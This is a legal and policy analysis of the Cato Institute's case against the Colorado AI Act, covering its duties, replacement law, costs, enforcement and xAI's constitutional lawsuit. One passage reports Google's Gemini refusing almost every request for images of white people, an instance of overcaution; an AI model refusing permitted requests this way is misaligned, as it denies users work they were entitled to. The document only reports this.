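# The Cato Institute's case against the Colorado AI Act and similar state bills

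## What the Colorado AI Act said and who at Cato opposed it

The Colorado AI Act was a state law meant to keep AI systems from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, age or disability in decisions about jobs, loans, housing, health care and similar matters. The Colorado General Assembly passed it as *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), and Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024. No US state had previously enacted such a broad law on the subject. Writers at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, have criticised the Act and similar bills in other states. The Act never took effect. The legislature delayed it and then replaced it with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which Polis signed on May 14, 2026, as the law firm DLA Piper explains in *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026).

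A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks the law, whether it uses a loan officer or a computer program to decide. The disagreement is mostly about whether a state should also require companies to look for discrimination in their AI systems beforehand, or only punish discrimination after it occurs.

David Inserra, who writes on free expression at Cato, would wait until someone uses an AI tool illegally. Colorado can already enforce existing laws against people who do that, he argued in *xAI Sues Over Yet Another Colorado Law That Threatens Free Expression* (2026). In his view the Act added only an order to developers to spend heavily on finding and preventing every way somebody might misuse their tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, favoured a duty to find and fix problems early, because otherwise nothing happens until an affected person comes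 forward. That person may have trouble doing so, because someone whom a screening program rejects doesn't know how it scored the other applicants and may not know that there was a program.

Robert Rodriguez, the Colorado Senate majority leader and the bill's sponsor, gave a similar reason for acting in advance, saying that many algorithms "have biases baked in". JD Supra's *OFCCP Week in Review* (2024) reprinted his remark and dismissed the law as a knee-jerk reaction to the unknown.

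### Which systems and decisions the Act covered

Most of the Act applied only to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in making one. A decision was consequential if it had a material effect on whether a Colorado resident got any of eight things, or on their cost or terms: education, employment, financial and lending services, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance and legal services. Whether a system was high-risk depended on how people used it, not on how powerful the underlying model was, so a crude scoring program could be high-risk if a landlord used it to choose tenants.

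An AI output counted as a "substantial factor" if it assisted with a decision and was capable of altering the outcome. The definition also covered any AI-generated content, prediction or recommendation about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. A manager who read the program's ranking and then made the final choice personally would still have been using a high-risk system.

Legislators excluded systems intended for narrow procedural tasks from the definition. They also excluded eighteen kinds of technology, including calculators, spreadsheets, spam filters and video games, unless the technology made a consequential decision or was a substantial factor in one. The list covered chatbots only if they were also subject to an "accepted use policy" that barred them from producing "discriminatory or harmful" content.

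Under the Act's wording, a chatbot that plays no part in a consequential decision isn't high-risk, whether or not its owner has a policy against discriminatory content, and one that does play a part loses the exclusion even with such a policy. The Act therefore didn't make every chatbot company ban discriminatory content or face its full duties. Rice, Lamont and Francis (2024), in *The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, remarked that critics might find the whole list redundant for this kind of reason. They thought the chatbot condition might still encourage good conduct without directly regulating it. A separate section covered ordinary chatbots, requiring companies to tell consumers that they were dealing with an AI system unless a reasonable person would find it obvious.

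### What counted as algorithmic discrimination

The Act counts it as algorithmic discrimination when using an AI system leads to "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that puts a person or group at a disadvantage because of a real or perceived characteristic. It lists age, color, disability, ethnicity, genetic information, limited proficiency in English, national origin, race, religion, reproductive health, sex and veteran status, along with any other classification that Colorado or federal law protects.

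Summaries of the definition tend to omit the word "unlawful". The National Association of Attorneys General's *A Deep Dive into Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act*, for example, paraphrased the definition as any differential "treatment or impact". With the word included, unequal results count only if some law forbids them. Rice and colleagues read the word as a possible sign that the sponsor wanted to confirm that existing civil rights law applies to AI, without expanding that law. They were less sure how the Act and the older statutes would fit together in practice.

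"Treatment or impact" refers to the two theories of liability that most federal discrimination laws recognise, according to the legal treatise chapter *Federal and State Anti-Discrimination Laws*. Disparate treatment occurs when an employer intentionally treats a worker worse because of a protected status. Disparate impact occurs when a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, whether or not anyone intended it.

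Suppose a program that isn't told applicants' sex ranks them partly by how long they have worked without a break, and it passes 60 of every 100 men and 35 of every 100 women. The employer may be liable for disparate impact if unbroken service has little to do with job performance, but the gap alone is probably lawful if it matters a great deal.

The advocacy group Public Justice, in *Disparate Impact*, defends the second theory by arguing that victims often have no evidence of what anyone intended. With software there may be no intention to find, since the people who built the ranking program may never have thought about women. The textbook chapter *Understanding United States anti-discrimination law* says, more cautiously, that the law applies equally when a decision maker uses machine learning but may be inadequate for some of the discrimination that arises.

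The Act also listed conduct that did not count as algorithmic discrimination. One exclusion covered private clubs that are not open to the public. Another allowed a company to offer, license or use a high-risk system "for the sole purpose of" testing its own systems for discrimination and legal compliance, or of "expanding an applicant, customer, or participant pool to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

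Inserra quotes only the end of this passage, from "to increase diversity" onward, and concludes that Colorado punishes the discrimination it dislikes while permitting the kind it favours. The words he leaves out narrow the exemption considerably. An employer could have used an AI tool to advertise a job to people who would not otherwise have heard of it, but the language about enlarging a pool does not cover choosing whom to hire from it. Part of his objection still holds when theatext is read in full, because the exemption depends on a company's motive and the legislature chose which motives qualify.

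### What companies had to do

The Act mainly required developers and deployers to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. Developers build or substantially modify AI systems, and deployers use the high-risk ones. A developer's duty covered only risks from the "intended and contracted uses" of its system, while a deployer's duty had no such limit.

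This duty was milder than the bills in California and the District of Columbia that would have outlawed algorithmic discrimination outright. Rice and colleagues infer from the contrast that Colorado's version probably did not impose strict liability. A company that took sensible precautions could have met its duty even if its system discriminated.

Take a software firm that sells the ranking program described above to an employer with 200 staff. The firm is the developer. It would have had to give the employer:

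- a description of the program's foreseeable uses and of the uses it knew to be harmful;
- summaries of the kinds of training data, and an account of how it had examined that data for bias;
- an account of the program's limitations, how the firm had tested it, and what it had done about discrimination risks;
- instructions for using and monitoring the program, and whatever else the employer needed for its own assessment.

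The firm also had to publish a summary of its high-risk systems and how it managed their risks. If its own testing showed that a system had caused discrimination, or was reasonably likely to have done so, it had ninety days to report the risks to the state attorney general and to every customer and other developer it knew to have the system. The same deadline applied if a customer credibly reported discrimination. Rice and colleagues report that companies objected to this rule in particular, arguing that a developer is badly placed to discover the effects of its customers' use of a system.

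The employer, as deployer, had more duties. It needed a risk management program that was reasonable given the company's size and recognised standards such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It had to complete an impact assessment every year and within ninety days of any substantial modification to the system. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose, data, performance, discrimination risks and monitoring, and the employer had to keep the records for at least three years after it last used the system. It also had to review the system every year to check that it was not discriminating. If the employer found discrimination, it too had ninety days to notify the attorney general.

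The employer had to tell applicants about the program before the decision. If it rejected an applicant, it had to give the main reasons, including how much the program had contributed and what data it had used, and let the applicant correct any wrong personal data. The applicant could also appeal, with human review where technically feasible, unless an appeal was not in the applicant's best interest, for instance because a delay might endanger someone's life.

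A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the risk program, the impact assessments and the public statement if it did not train the system on its own data and met certain other conditions. It still had to use reasonable care, give notices and offer appeals. Small developers had no such exemption. Insurers and banks already under comparable rules counted as compliant. Under another clause, nothing in the Act imposed an obligation that adversely affected anyone's First Amendment right to free speech.

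Only the attorney general could enforce the Act, so individuals could not sue under it. In an enforcement action, the law presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it had complied with the relevant section and any rules the attorney general had issued. The attorney general could rebut this presumption with evidence. A company also had a defence if it discovered and fixed a violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review, and otherwise followed the NIST framework and a matching international standard, or an accepted equivalent. EFF thought the Act was a solid foundation but weak on enforcement, and wanted individuals to have the right to sue.

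### Where the bill came from and what the governor disliked

In 2023 the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group in Washington, convened a bipartisan working group of lawmakers from several states, as it recounts in *Colorado Enacts First Comprehensive U.S. Law Governing Artificial Intelligence Systems*. Rodriguez and James Maroney, a Connecticut state senator, led the consultations behind the Act, which was modeled on Maroney's own bill, SB 2. That bill passed the Connecticut Senate but died in the House after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, according to *Colorado is first state to pass broad AI legislation* (2024) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group. Colorado's version passed the state Senate 28 to 7 and the House 41 to 22, The Sum & Substance reported in *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill*.

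Polis came close to Lamont's position but signed the bill. In a letter to lawmakers quoted by The Colorado Sun (2024), he welcomed the effort to prevent discrimination but worried about the law's effect on an industry that was "fueling critical technological advancements" in the state. He hoped the law would further a national conversation, and he asked industry and others to "fine tune the provisions" before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Government's *Sweeping Colorado AI Bill Signed by Governor as He Urges Changes* (2024).

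Polis's most specific complaint was about intent. He wrote that anti-discrimination laws usually target intentional conduct, whereas this bill regulated the results of AI use "regardless of intent", and he urged the legislature to reconsider. *Colorado Opens Door to an AI Patchwork as Congress Procrastinates*, from the free-market R Street Institute, emphasized the passage under a heading about a governor indicting his own law. Polis overstated the contrast. Disparate impact, which does not require intent, is an established theory under most federal discrimination laws, and the word "unlawful" tied the Act to discrimination that the law already forbade. The Act added a duty to look for that discrimination.

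### Cato's writers

Two people wrote most of Cato's criticism, and they object to different things. Jennifer Huddleston works on technology policy and is mainly concerned with which level of government makes the rules. In *Comments of Jennifer Huddleston in response to Request for Information*, a submission to the US Justice Department, Huddleston (2025) argued that AI crosses state lines by nature, so separate state laws make one company follow differing rules at the same time, which raises costs, especially for small firms. She would let states govern their own agencies' use of AI and leave the interstate market to Congress. She mentions Colorado's Act in only one sentence of the submission, as an example of a law that its own state had postponed partly because of its cost.

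Inserra is a fellow for free expression and technology. He sees what an AI model will or won't generate as an editorial choice like a newspaper's, and argues that a law making developers guard against discriminatory outputs will push them to suppress lawful speech. A federal statute with the same content would resolve Huddleston's complaint but not Inserra's.

A third Cato writer, Juan Londoño, has more recently taken up the federal side. The main texts, by date:

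- **July 16, 2024.** Inserra (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, presents generative AI as a means of expression that regulation puts at risk.
- **June 12, 2025.** Huddleston's blog post *Preventing the Patchwork Promotes Innovation*, which she cites in her later submission, backs a moratorium on state AI policy.
- **September 12, 2025.** Huddleston asks for one federal framework, if regulation is necessary at all.
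- **Late 2025.** A Cato Institute post, probably also Huddleston's, supports preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law) and holds that general laws already cover discrimination.
- **April 22, 2026.** Inserra supports a lawsuit against the Act by xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok.
- **April 2026.** Huddleston's companion post, to which Inserra links, takes up the same lawsuit and the limits on state power over interstate commerce.
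- **October 9, 2026.** Londoño (2026), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, wants any federal AI law to override state laws, and calls a patchwork costly and confusing.
- **November 13, 2026.** Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, sees an opening for light federal regulation that could survive a presidential veto.

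## Evidence from the law's text, its costs and its replacement

Part of Cato's argument against the Act has nothing to do with the Constitution. The fullest version is in a late-2025 post from the Cato Institute, whose author mentions having written on the same theme that June, as Huddleston had. Inserra gives a shorter version in his post on the xAI lawsuit. Put together, the argument runs like this:

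1. Fraud and discrimination are already illegal, whatever tool a person uses to commit them.
2. If somebody uses AI to discriminate, the fault lies with that person and not with the technology.
3. A duty to audit systems in advance therefore burdens many companies whose products harm nobody, and small companies most.
4. A statute fixes its requirements at one moment, while AI keeps changing.

The post concludes that before writing a law about AI, legislators should ask whether the problem is new and, if it isn't, clarify or update existing laws instead. For instance, a state could make clear that using AI does not excuse a violation.

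Discrimination by software is still discrimination, but the post's phrase "bad actors" fits fraud better than disparate impact, which can occur without any intent to discriminate.

The author also counts Colorado's law among "model-level regulations", which is a poor description because the Act's main duties depended on how people used a system. The complaint about fixed requirements partly applies to the Act's deadlines and yearly assessments. Its central duty, though, was only reasonable care, which a company could show by following the NIST framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). NIST can revise that framework without the legislature's approval. Other critics thought the Act too vague, as Taft's *Colorado Gives Businesses Breathing Room Before AI Act Takes Effect* notes. Changing a law to reduce either rigidity or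 vagueness will often increase the other.

### One hiring program under three sets of rules

If the same employer with 200 staff used a program that passed 50 of 100 male applicants and 35 of 100 female applicants, the women's pass rate would be 0.70 of the men's. A rule of thumb in US employment law treats a ratio below four-fifths as a sign of adverse impact, so the program would have had to pass at least 40 women to meet that threshold. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about three times in a hundred. The employer would have good reason to investigate the program, but the ratio doesn't establish whether anyone broke the law.

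A rejected woman could bring a disparate impact claim under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, as Venable's *Another Blow to Disparate Impact* (2025) explains. The employer would then have to show that what the program measures is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. It is less certain that the program's maker could be held liable, because Title VII mainly covers employers, employment agencies and unions.

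The table compares that position with the two Colorado laws. The last row is based on the text of the replacement law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*.

| | Maker of the program | Employer, before using it | Employer, afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination law alone | No general duty to audit | No general duty to audit | Must justify the program if someone brings a case |
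| Colorado AI Act | Reasonable care; documents on testing and bias; 90 days to report discrimination | Reasonable care; risk program; impact assessment; notice to applicants | Reasons and appeal for those rejected; yearly review; 90 days to report discrimination |
| SB 26-189 | Documents on uses, training data and known limits; notice of material updates | Notice that it uses the program | Explanation within 30 days of a rejection; correction of data and human review on request |

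The laws differ most in whether anyone has to calculate the 0.70 ratio. The 2024 Act required a yearly review for discrimination, which an employer could hardly have done without comparing pass rates. If the gap between those rates turned out to be unlawful, the employer would have had to tell the attorney general, perhaps before any applicant had complained.

SB 26-189 does not require anyone to compare the program's pass rates for men and women. A woman whom the employer rejects learns what part the program played in the decision. She can ask for the program's name, version and maker, and for the kinds and sources of personal data it used. She can also ask for a human to reconsider her application, which the employer must allow "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have authority to overturn the decision and may not simply default to the program's output. But she and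 the reviewer may never learn that the program passes women at 70 percent of the rate for men, so the employer could correct several rejections without fixing their cause.

The new law also departs from the idea that the wrongdoer is always the user. In a case under state discrimination law, a court must divide fault between the maker and the employer according to what each did. The maker is liable only if the employer used the program in a way the maker intended, advertised or contracted for. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination onto the other, except a maker whose customer used the program in an unintended way.

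### Who would bring the case

Relying on existing law works only if someone enforces it. EFF argues that no agency will ever have the resources to pursue every violation, and that some agencies come under the influence of the industries they regulate. For example, Illinois and Texas laws give people similar biometric privacy rights, but in EFF's view people in Illinois have far more privacy in practice because they can sue.

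Federal agencies have pulled back considerably from disparate impact since 2025. In April of that year, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which makes it federal policy to eliminate disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible", as Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) recounts. In May, Andrea Lucas, chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), said the agency would not investigate or sue over neutral employment practices that have unequal outcomes.

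In September 2025 an internal memo told EEOC staff to close, by the end of the month, nearly all pending charges that rested solely on unintentional discrimination. The workers would get letters allowing them to sue within ninety days, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers’ Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). If a charge also alleged intentional discrimination, staff were to investigate only that allegation, the law firm Littler reports. The agency also planned to rescind its part of the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule and tell employers how to justify a selection method with an adverse impact. It projected final action for November 2026, according to the National Law Review.

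None of this repeals disparate-impact theory, which Congress codified in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. A rejected applicant can still go to court, but without federal investigators to gather the evidence. A delivery driver named Cross filed a charge with the EEOC's Denver office, alleging that Amazon's quotas forced drivers to forgo bathroom breaks and so hurt women more than men. The office had been investigating since January 2024 when the memo arrived. The agency has had at least one "win" in the litigation that followed, according to Duane Morris' *The EEOC Can Chart Its Own Path*.

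Private lawyers may not take over the work. Seyfarth, a firm that defends employers, observes that plaintiffs' lawyers have avoided large hiring cases because they are expensive and it is hard to identify who lost out. A case over the program in the example would have both problems.

Inserra's claim about what Colorado can do still holds, because a federal order to federal agencies doesn't stop the state from enforcing its own Anti-Discrimination Act. But the claim is weaker as a reason to expect the state to catch a program like this one under existing law, since the state would have to find cases that federal investigators no longer look for.

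### What the cost figures measure

Neither of the two Cato posts quantifies the burden. The best-known official figures cover the state's own expenses, not what a software firm or an employer would have spent. Taft reports that Colorado's budget director, Mark Ferrandino, said the Act could cost the state $2.5 million to $5 million a year to implement, and that Polis said it could be as much as $6 million. Both figures were forecasts from an administration that wanted the law changed.

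The legislature gave the state's Department of Law $46,190 for SB 26-189 in the 2026–27 fiscal year, assuming the department would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Ferrandino's low estimate was more than fifty times as large. The comparison is rough because the appropriation covers one department in a year when the law applies for only six months, while Ferrandino seems to have meant the whole state government. Still, legislators evidently expected the new law to be much cheaper to run.

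Cato offers no data for its point about small firms, but its reasoning is sound, though limited. If an impact assessment costs every firm the same, it takes a hundred times as large a share of revenue from a firm with $2 million in sales as from one with $200 million. Colorado's lawmakers had partly accepted this when they excused many small deployers from the assessments.

Nobody ever had to comply with the Act, so Cato has no data on how large the burden would have been, and the Act's supporters have none on how much discrimination it would have prevented. Some companies probably spent money preparing, as Taft advised them to do during the delay.

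### The failed amendments of 2025

Polis, the attorney general and the bill's sponsors called for changes in a joint letter in June 2024, a month after the signing. Agreeing on them took almost two years. An amending bill, SB 318, failed in the regular session of 2025, and Representative Brianna Titone, one of the Act's sponsors, blocked a late attempt to delay the Act with a filibuster, according to Simon in *Colorado’s AI Act*.

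Polis then put the Act on the agenda of a special session that August. Lawmakers introduced four competing bills. One would have replaced the Act with "technology-neutral anti-discrimination" language, which is close to what Cato's writers recommend. Another would have left little beyond minimal disclosures, and a third would have confined the Act to employment and public safety. Rodriguez proposed a thirteen-page rewrite built around transparency. More than a hundred companies and organisations hired about 150 lobbyists to influence the rewrite, Simon writes, citing an Axios Denver analysis.

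Rodriguez and other leading Democrats thought they had a deal on the night of August 24. It collapsed over joint and several liability, which would have let a person harmed by an AI system recover full damages from either the developer or the deployer. Rodriguez withdrew the provision, but too late to save the deal. He then reduced the bill to a delay of the law's effective date from February 1 to June 30, 2026.

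Simon took the outcome as proof that the Act had become established and "refuses to be moved", but the legislature repealed it less than nine months later.

### The replacement

In October 2025 Polis convened a working group, which unanimously endorsed a new framework in March 2026. That framework became the basis of SB 26-189, according to Mintz's *Colorado's Not Finished Regulating AI*. While legislators were considering the framework, xAI sued over the old law and the federal government joined the case. The law firm Reed Smith reports that sponsors introduced the bill on May 1, 2026, twelve days before the session was due to end. Polis signed it on May 14.

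The new law meets several of Cato's objections. It drops the general duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, along with the required risk programs, impact assessments and reports to the attorney general, changes that EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) criticizes. Discrimination claims rest on the state's existing statutes. One clause provides that using an automated tool does not excuse or justify a violation, which is very close to the clarification the Cato post said a state could make.

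The exclusion for chatbots has also changed in a way that bears on Inserra's worry about speech. It used to call for a policy against "discriminatory or harmful" content, but the policy no longer has to address what the chatbot may say. A chatbot now qualifies if nobody markets or intends it for consequential decisions and its use policy forbids people to use its output in them.

Other objections still stand. Makers must document their products and employers must give notices whether or not anybody has been harmed, and human review will take staff time. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) points out in *A view from DC* that the law covers nonprofits and has no exemption for small organisations. Small employers lose less than it might seem, because the duties the old Act excused them from no longer exist for anyone. The attorney general must also give a company sixty days to fix a violation before suing,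 if the violation can be fixed and was neither knowing nor repeated, but this protection expires in 2030.

Mintz thinks the new law reaches more decisions than the old one, because it applies whenever a tool "materially influences" the result. Mintz seems to have misread the definition, joining its two halves with "or". The statute uses "and", so the output must be more than a trivial factor and must also affect the outcome. Under the 2024 Act, an output only had to assist with a decision and be capable of altering it.

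There is no good evidence that Cato caused any of these changes. Polis had wanted changes since the day he signed the Act, the industry lobbied hard for them, and a lawsuit was pending. In the Colorado Senate Democrats' *Senate Approves Legislation to Establish Colorado’s Regulatory Framework on Automated Decision-Making Technology*, James Coleman, the Senate president and a sponsor, said the bill reflected "years of work" to find a policy that protected consumers and was reasonable for businesses to comply with. Cato's writers do not appear to have published an assessment of SB 26-189. Inserra's post came out nine days before the bill was introduced.

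### The unfinished rules

Much of the law's practical burden depends on rules that the attorney general must adopt by January 1, 2027, the day the law takes effect. His office published a first draft on August 11, 2026. Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft extended obligations to "midstream" developers and set detailed standards for disclosures and human review. The law firm Seyfarth warned that companies might have to do much more to comply than the statute alone suggests.

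A revised draft followed on October 6. In comments for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) objected most sharply to the draft's presumption that a program materially influenced a decision if an employee looked at its output about a person and then made a decision consistent with it. In the hiring example, a recruiter who reads a low score and rejects the applicant would trigger the presumption even if the recruiter would have rejected her anyway. Crenshaw calls this confusing correlation with causation. The employer could rebut the presumption, for instance with evidence that the recruiter had independently reviewed substantial information. Without some such presumption, however, an employer could escape the law by having somebody approve every score and call the decision human.

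The draft would also require employers to name the sources of the personal data behind a decision, including specific data brokers. The Chamber thinks naming categories of sources would be enough. Crenshaw also complained that the state had published no quantitative estimate of what the rules would cost businesses. The attorney general's office said it would focus enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. The Chamber replied that such a statement is not binding, and asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations taking effect.

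Technology and banking groups raised the same concern about timing at the public hearing on October 26, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC, by contrast, testified that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility for harm. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan still gave the start date as January 1, 2027.

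## Evidence from constitutional case law

Inserra thinks the Colorado AI Act violated the First Amendment, and he would have objected to it even if complying had cost nothing. He explained why on April 22, 2026, in support of xAI's lawsuit against the state. The lawsuit also claims that one state may not write rules for a national market, which is closer to Huddleston's concern. No court has ruled on either argument, and existing precedent supports only part of each.

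### The free speech argument

Inserra's argument has five steps:

1. A company that builds a generative AI tool makes expressive choices when it selects training data, gives some information more weight and restricts what the tool may produce.
2. The First Amendment protects those choices, as it protects a newspaper's decisions about which opinion pieces to run.
3. Colorado would have punished AI tools for some discriminatory outputs while exempting discrimination meant "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".
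4. The Act therefore favoured one viewpoint over another, which the First Amendment forbids.
5. AI has countless uses, so developers trying to prevent every output that Colorado might call discriminatory would suppress lawful speech too.

The fifth step could hold even if the fourth failed, because a law that treats all viewpoints alike can still frighten companies into blocking too much.

Much of this goes back to the briefing paper that Inserra published in July 2024, two months after Polis signed the Act, although the paper does not mention Colorado. He argued that regulation threatens expression in two ways. It keeps new companies out of the market, which leaves users with the norms of the existing ones, and some of it directly targets content such as misinformation and hate speech. His main example of lost expression came from a private company, Google, whose Gemini had refused almost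 every request for images of white people. Inserra accepted Google's right to sell such a product and expected unhappy users to switch, which is easier with a chatbot than with a social network.

In 2024 he said little about the Constitution, beyond remarking that explicit viewpoint rules "could raise constitutional issues". Informal pressure on companies worried him more. The paper also dealt mostly with tools for writing, drawing and looking things up, while Colorado's Act dealt mostly with hiring, lending and similar decisions. His 2026 argument is weakest where it moves from those tools to these decisions.

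### What the Supreme Court has decided

Two of Inserra's cases concern people who select and arrange other people's speech. In *Hurley* (1995), the Court held that Massachusetts could not use its anti-discrimination law to make the private organisers of a Boston parade include a gay group. The organisers had no single message, but the Court protected their choice of marchers, which helps a company whose model blends many sources. The justices added that laws against discrimination by businesses open to the public do not generally violate the First Amendment.

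*Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is closer to AI. Florida and Texas had restricted how social media companies moderate posts, and Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a majority that a platform engages in expression when it curates a feed according to its own standards. The Court set aside both lower court rulings, including one against Florida, and told the lower courts to examine the laws' full range of applications, though Inserra describes it as having rebuffed the two laws. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, asked in a separate opinion whether the answer would change if a company let an AI model choose what to remove.

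Under *Hurley* and *Moody*, a court would probably protect a developer's decisions about how its chatbot discusses politics or history. The cases offer much weaker support for protecting a score that a program assigns to a job applicant.

Colorado lost the other three cases, and Inserra presents them as a record of hostility to speech. *Masterpiece Cakeshop* (2018) has almost no bearing on AI. The Court found that state officials had shown hostility to a baker's religious beliefs, but did not decide whether a wedding cake is speech. Inserra grants that the ruling was narrow.

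In *303 Creative* (2023), the Court held that Colorado could not force a designer to create wedding websites expressing messages she disagreed with. Colorado had agreed that the websites were expressive, but it has not conceded this about Grok. The Act did not require any chatbot to endorse anything, though the ruling would be a serious obstacle to a law requiring a chatbot to endorse diversity programs.

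In *Chiles* (2026), a Christian counselor challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy. By Inserra's account, the Court sided with her 8 to 1, holding that the state was regulating her speech based on viewpoint. Kagan wrote separately that it doesn't matter which side the state prefers. If a chatbot's advice is speech, *Chiles* makes it hard for a state to permit one side of an argument and forbid the other, even in a licensed profession. But the counselor treated clients only by talking, whereas the Act depended on what happened to someone who wanted a job or a loan.

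### Whether a score is speech

The main problem with Inserra's argument is that he treats a discriminatory decision as a discriminatory statement. If Grok writes an offensive essay claiming that women make poor engineers, the essay isn't algorithmic discrimination under the Act because nobody has lost a job. But if an employer has Grok rank applicants and it marks women down for being women, the Act applies because the employer's use of the ranking is unlawful treatment.

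Governments have long been able to regulate the second kind of case. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), the Supreme Court explained that a ban on racial discrimination in hiring still regulates conduct when it requires an employer to take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. A score that causes an unlawful rejection seems at least as closely tied to conduct as the sign.

xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) has a partial answer, which is that the Act put duties on the developer before anybody had made a decision. A score also conveys information. The Court treated a credit report as speech in *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), but gave it reduced protection because it concerned no public issue. An applicant's score would probably get no more.

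Whether a chatbot's ordinary answers are speech is also unsettled. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies, whose chatbot her fourteen-year-old son had used before his suicide. Conway was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' First Amendment rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. xAI also invokes the rights of its chatbot Grok's users, citing a 1965 case in which the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive foreign propaganda even though its foreign authors had no First Amendment rights.

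A later case did little to settle the matter. In July 2026 xAI challenged a Minnesota ban on "nudification" technology, which turns ordinary pictures of people into realistic nude images. A federal judge refused to block the ban on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that the judge also found that the balance of equities favoured the state "heavily". xAI has appealed.

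### How much lawful speech was at risk

Inserra's fifth step is a prediction about what developers would do that nobody can check against experience. xAI gives the most detailed account of how it might come true. Its consumer chatbot and business products run on the same Grok model. One way to reduce a model's bias is to retrain it on altered text, such as by adding "she worked as an engineer" wherever the data has "he worked as an engineer". A company that did this to make its hiring product fairer would also change the answers everyone else gets.

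xAI had less burdensome ways to comply. It claims that every method of meeting the duty of care would change the model's training data, architecture or fine-tuning, but its own list of methods includes rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. A company can rewrite the system prompt for one product without changing its others. The developer's duty also covered only "intended and contracted uses". xAI's consumer terms already prohibit high-stakes automated decisions about jobs, credit and housing, but its business terms don't expressly ban them. Most of its exposure therefore came from products it sells to businesses, and it could have reduced that exposure by contract, though it would have lost some sales.

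Still, Inserra has a point that developers may be too cautious. Whether a gap in pass rates is unlawful depends partly on the job, which the employer knows better than the developer, so a developer in doubt has a reason to block more than the law requires. The Act was also broad enough that it could have covered some clerical uses of AI. xAI gives the example of a judge who uses AI to make a spreadsheet of clerkship applicants with their law schools and grades. The spreadsheet could have triggered the Act because it is AI-generated content that the judge uses as a basis for hiring, even though the AI did not evaluate the applicants. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's replacement law exempts clerical uses.

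### The exemption and viewpoint

xAI overlooks the same limits on the diversity exemption as Inserra does. The company quotes the words confining it to systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, but then argues as if they weren't there. It says Colorado would have given it a "safe harbor" if it built an AI solely to increase diversity. That leaves out the pool. Grok could hardly have qualified in any case, since xAI sells it for coding, research, drafting emails and much else.

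Outside the exemption, the definition protected everyone equally. xAI itself cites a study in which Anthropic researchers found that the Claude 2 model favoured women and non-white people in some simulated decisions. If an employer had used such a model to hire and unlawfully passed over white men as a result, that would have been algorithmic discrimination under the Act.

A narrow exemption can still be unconstitutional. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), which xAI cites, the Supreme Court held that a city may not single out speech for its viewpoint, even within a category it could ban entirely. If the outputs were speech, Colorado would have had to justify treating a tool that finds applicants to increase diversity better than one that finds them for another reason. But the Court also said that a general law against job discrimination may incidentally restrict speech because it targets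 conduct. The viewpoint argument, like the others, therefore depends on the unsettled question of whether Colorado was regulating speech at all.

### Required disclosures

xAI has a second First Amendment claim that avoids this difficulty, and it is probably the better one. The Act would have made xAI write documents and a public statement about how it dealt with discrimination risks. Those are plainly words, whatever a score is. Courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to state facts that are "purely factual" and "uncontroversial", but xAI replies that the lenient rule covers only advertising and that researchers disagree about what bias in AI is and how to measure it. It cites a 2025 ruling by the federal court in Colorado, in another case against the state's attorney general, for the view that compelled statements about a product's risks deserve strict scrutiny. A court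 that went as far as xAI wants would put a good many ordinary product warnings in doubt.

This claim could outlast the Act because SB 26-189 still requires makers to supply documents. Colorado could defend that requirement more easily than one that makes a company explain how it fights discrimination, since it could argue that the documents state plain facts about a product.

### Rules that reach across state lines

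The Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. Courts infer from this that states may not discriminate against or unduly burden that commerce, even where Congress has passed no law. Inserra says only that the Colorado case raises "incredibly important" questions about a patchwork of state laws and their effect on innovation, and leaves the subject to Huddleston's companion post.

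None of the main state AI laws treats out-of-state companies worse than local ones, according to Vanderbilt Law School's *HAL 9000 Among the Several States*. That leaves challengers to argue either that a law controls business outside the state or that its burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive compared with its local benefits, the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

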